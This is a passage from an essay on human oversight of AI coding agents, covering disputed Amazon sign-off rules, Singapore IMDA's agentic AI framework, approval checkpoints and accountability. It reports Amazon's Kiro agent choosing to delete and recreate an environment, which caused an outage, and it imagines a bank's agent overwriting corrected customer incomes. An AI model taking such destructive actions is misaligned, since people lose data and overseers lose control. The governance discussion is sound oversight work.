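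In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on three of its plans. Many people who use those apps aren't programmers, and some may not recognise a high-stakes action.

### The dispute over sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon had responded to a series of outages by requiring senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level engineers. Amazon denies having such a requirement.

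Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, gives both accounts. According to the Financial Times, Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, set out the sign-off rule in an email before a meeting about the outages. A briefing for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" linked to AI-assisted changes and other causes. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for the meeting, and that the later one omitted the reference to AI.

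Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that only one involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools were false.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. NDTV's *Amazon announces a 90-day code safety reset across critical engineering systems*, citing Business Insider, describes temporary measures to add "controlled friction" to changes in about 335 important systems. If those measures apply to all changes, they aren't specific to AI. Treadwell could also have proposed a sign-off rule that never took effect. Outsiders can't tell whether either explanation is right without the full documents, so Amazon isn't a reliable example of a company that requires senior sign-off for AI-assisted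 work.

Such a rule could also require more reviewing than senior engineers have time for. If ten junior engineers each make six AI-assisted changes a day and a proper review takes ten minutes, one senior engineer would need ten hours a day to review them all. The rule might not have prevented the incident that Amazon describes either, because a senior engineer could check the change carefully and still not know that it was based on an outdated wiki.

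### What Singapore asks of organisations that use agents

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* for organisations that deploy agents. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do once there are many of them. Financial regulators have similar doubts about reviewing every case. IMDA recommends that organisations set limits on what an agent can do before it starts work, and save human approval for the steps where it matters most.

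An organisation should first consider how much harm the agent could do, which depends partly on whether it can reach sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. It should then give the agent only the tools and data it needs. Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, so that the organisation can trace what it did. Users generally shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have. At the invented bank, an engineer who isn't allowed to change the 10% line couldn't have an agent change it for her.

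IMDA wants organisations to define checkpoints where an agent needs human approval. It suggests them for high-stakes decisions, for irreversible actions such as payments and permanent deletion, and for unusual behaviour, such as an agent opening a database outside its job. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as for purchases above a certain amount. Approval requests should be short and clear, without long logs. Organisations should also train approvers, audit whether their oversight works, and use automated monitoring alongside human oversight.

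Under the guidance, organisations that deploy agents, and the people who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. IMDA suggests that leaders define the permitted uses, product teams build and test the agents, security teams protect them, and users follow the rules and report faults. Contracts should specify what outside suppliers must do. If a contract leaves gaps, the organisation should reconsider whether it can accept the risk.

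A revised version from May 2026 is more specific about auditing. IMDA now suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to respond, since few rejections or very quick answers may indicate rubber-stamping. An organisation would learn more by timing only the answers on risky actions, because quickly approving a harmless command is not a problem. The revision also recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails, for example because no supervisor is available.

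The new version includes an example from Tencent, a Chinese technology company. Its coding agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run commands, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. That addresses uninformative prompts, but a mistaken agent could write a mistaken explanation. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checker for a similar reason. A person probably needs some explanation, so it would be safer if separate software worked out which files a command would change.

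### Who owns an action that a machine approved

Suppose the checker allows the invented bank's agent to overwrite the 1,200 incomes, erasing corrections that loan officers had made. The bank then refuses some applicants it should have accepted. The checker can't be the decision owner, because it can't face consequences. The remaining candidates are the engineer who gave the agent its task, the person who set its limits, the bank, and the company that supplied the agent and its checker.

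The bank's engineer chose the task and its wording. The Gusto engineer who checks his own production work says, "Ultimately, you’re still responsible for what happens." Holding her responsible is fair if she gave a careless instruction or switched off a safeguard. It is much less fair if the bank made the checker the default and expected her to run four agents at once, which would put her in a position like that of Uber's test driver.

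The person who set an agent's limits may have had more influence than the person who approved its actions. In December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business involved Kiro, its AI coding agent. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that engineers let Kiro make changes and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon describes the outage as an extremely limited event affecting one service. It blames misconfigured access controls, which it says could happen with any developer tool, and has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. If Amazon is right, the decisive mistake came before the agent acted, when somebody gave it or its user too much access.

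The bank is the obvious party to answer to the refused applicants, who have no relationship with the engineer or the software supplier. IMDA also holds the deployer, here the bank, accountable. But that doesn't identify who at the bank must find out what happened and change the process.

The provider built the checker, knows how often it fails and chooses the default setting, so it should be accountable to the bank if it hid a known weakness or changed the checker without warning. Anthropic has published its checker's error rates and warned customers about high-stakes changes, which makes it harder for a customer who ignored the warning to blame Anthropic. A provider also can't know that a particular column of incomes contains manual corrections.

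The best decision owner is probably the person who allowed this kind of action to go ahead without human approval, provided she can also change that rule. For the same reason, the head of lending answers for approvals nobody read. At the invented bank, the decision owner here would be the data manager, who already answers for the feed. The engineer would still answer for her instructions and for anything she approved herself.

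The bank could write this down before the next repair.

| Agent's action | What the bank requires | Who answers inside the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Read the feed's code | Nothing | Data manager |
| Edit a copy of the code | An engineer reviews it before it goes live | The engineer who reviews it |
| Look up customer records | The checker allows it; the agent can't change them | Data manager |
| Overwrite customer records | The engineer sees sample changes and confirms there is a backup | Engineer for the approval, data manager for the procedure |
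| Email the supplier | The engineer reads the message and sends it | Engineer |
| Change the 10% line | The agent has no access | Head of lending |

The table is useful only if the bank can reconstruct what happened. The bank's log should record the engineer's exact words, the agent's action, and the person, rule or version of the checker that allowed it. The exact words matter because the engineer and the data manager may disagree about whether "fix the incomes" gave the agent permission to overwrite them.
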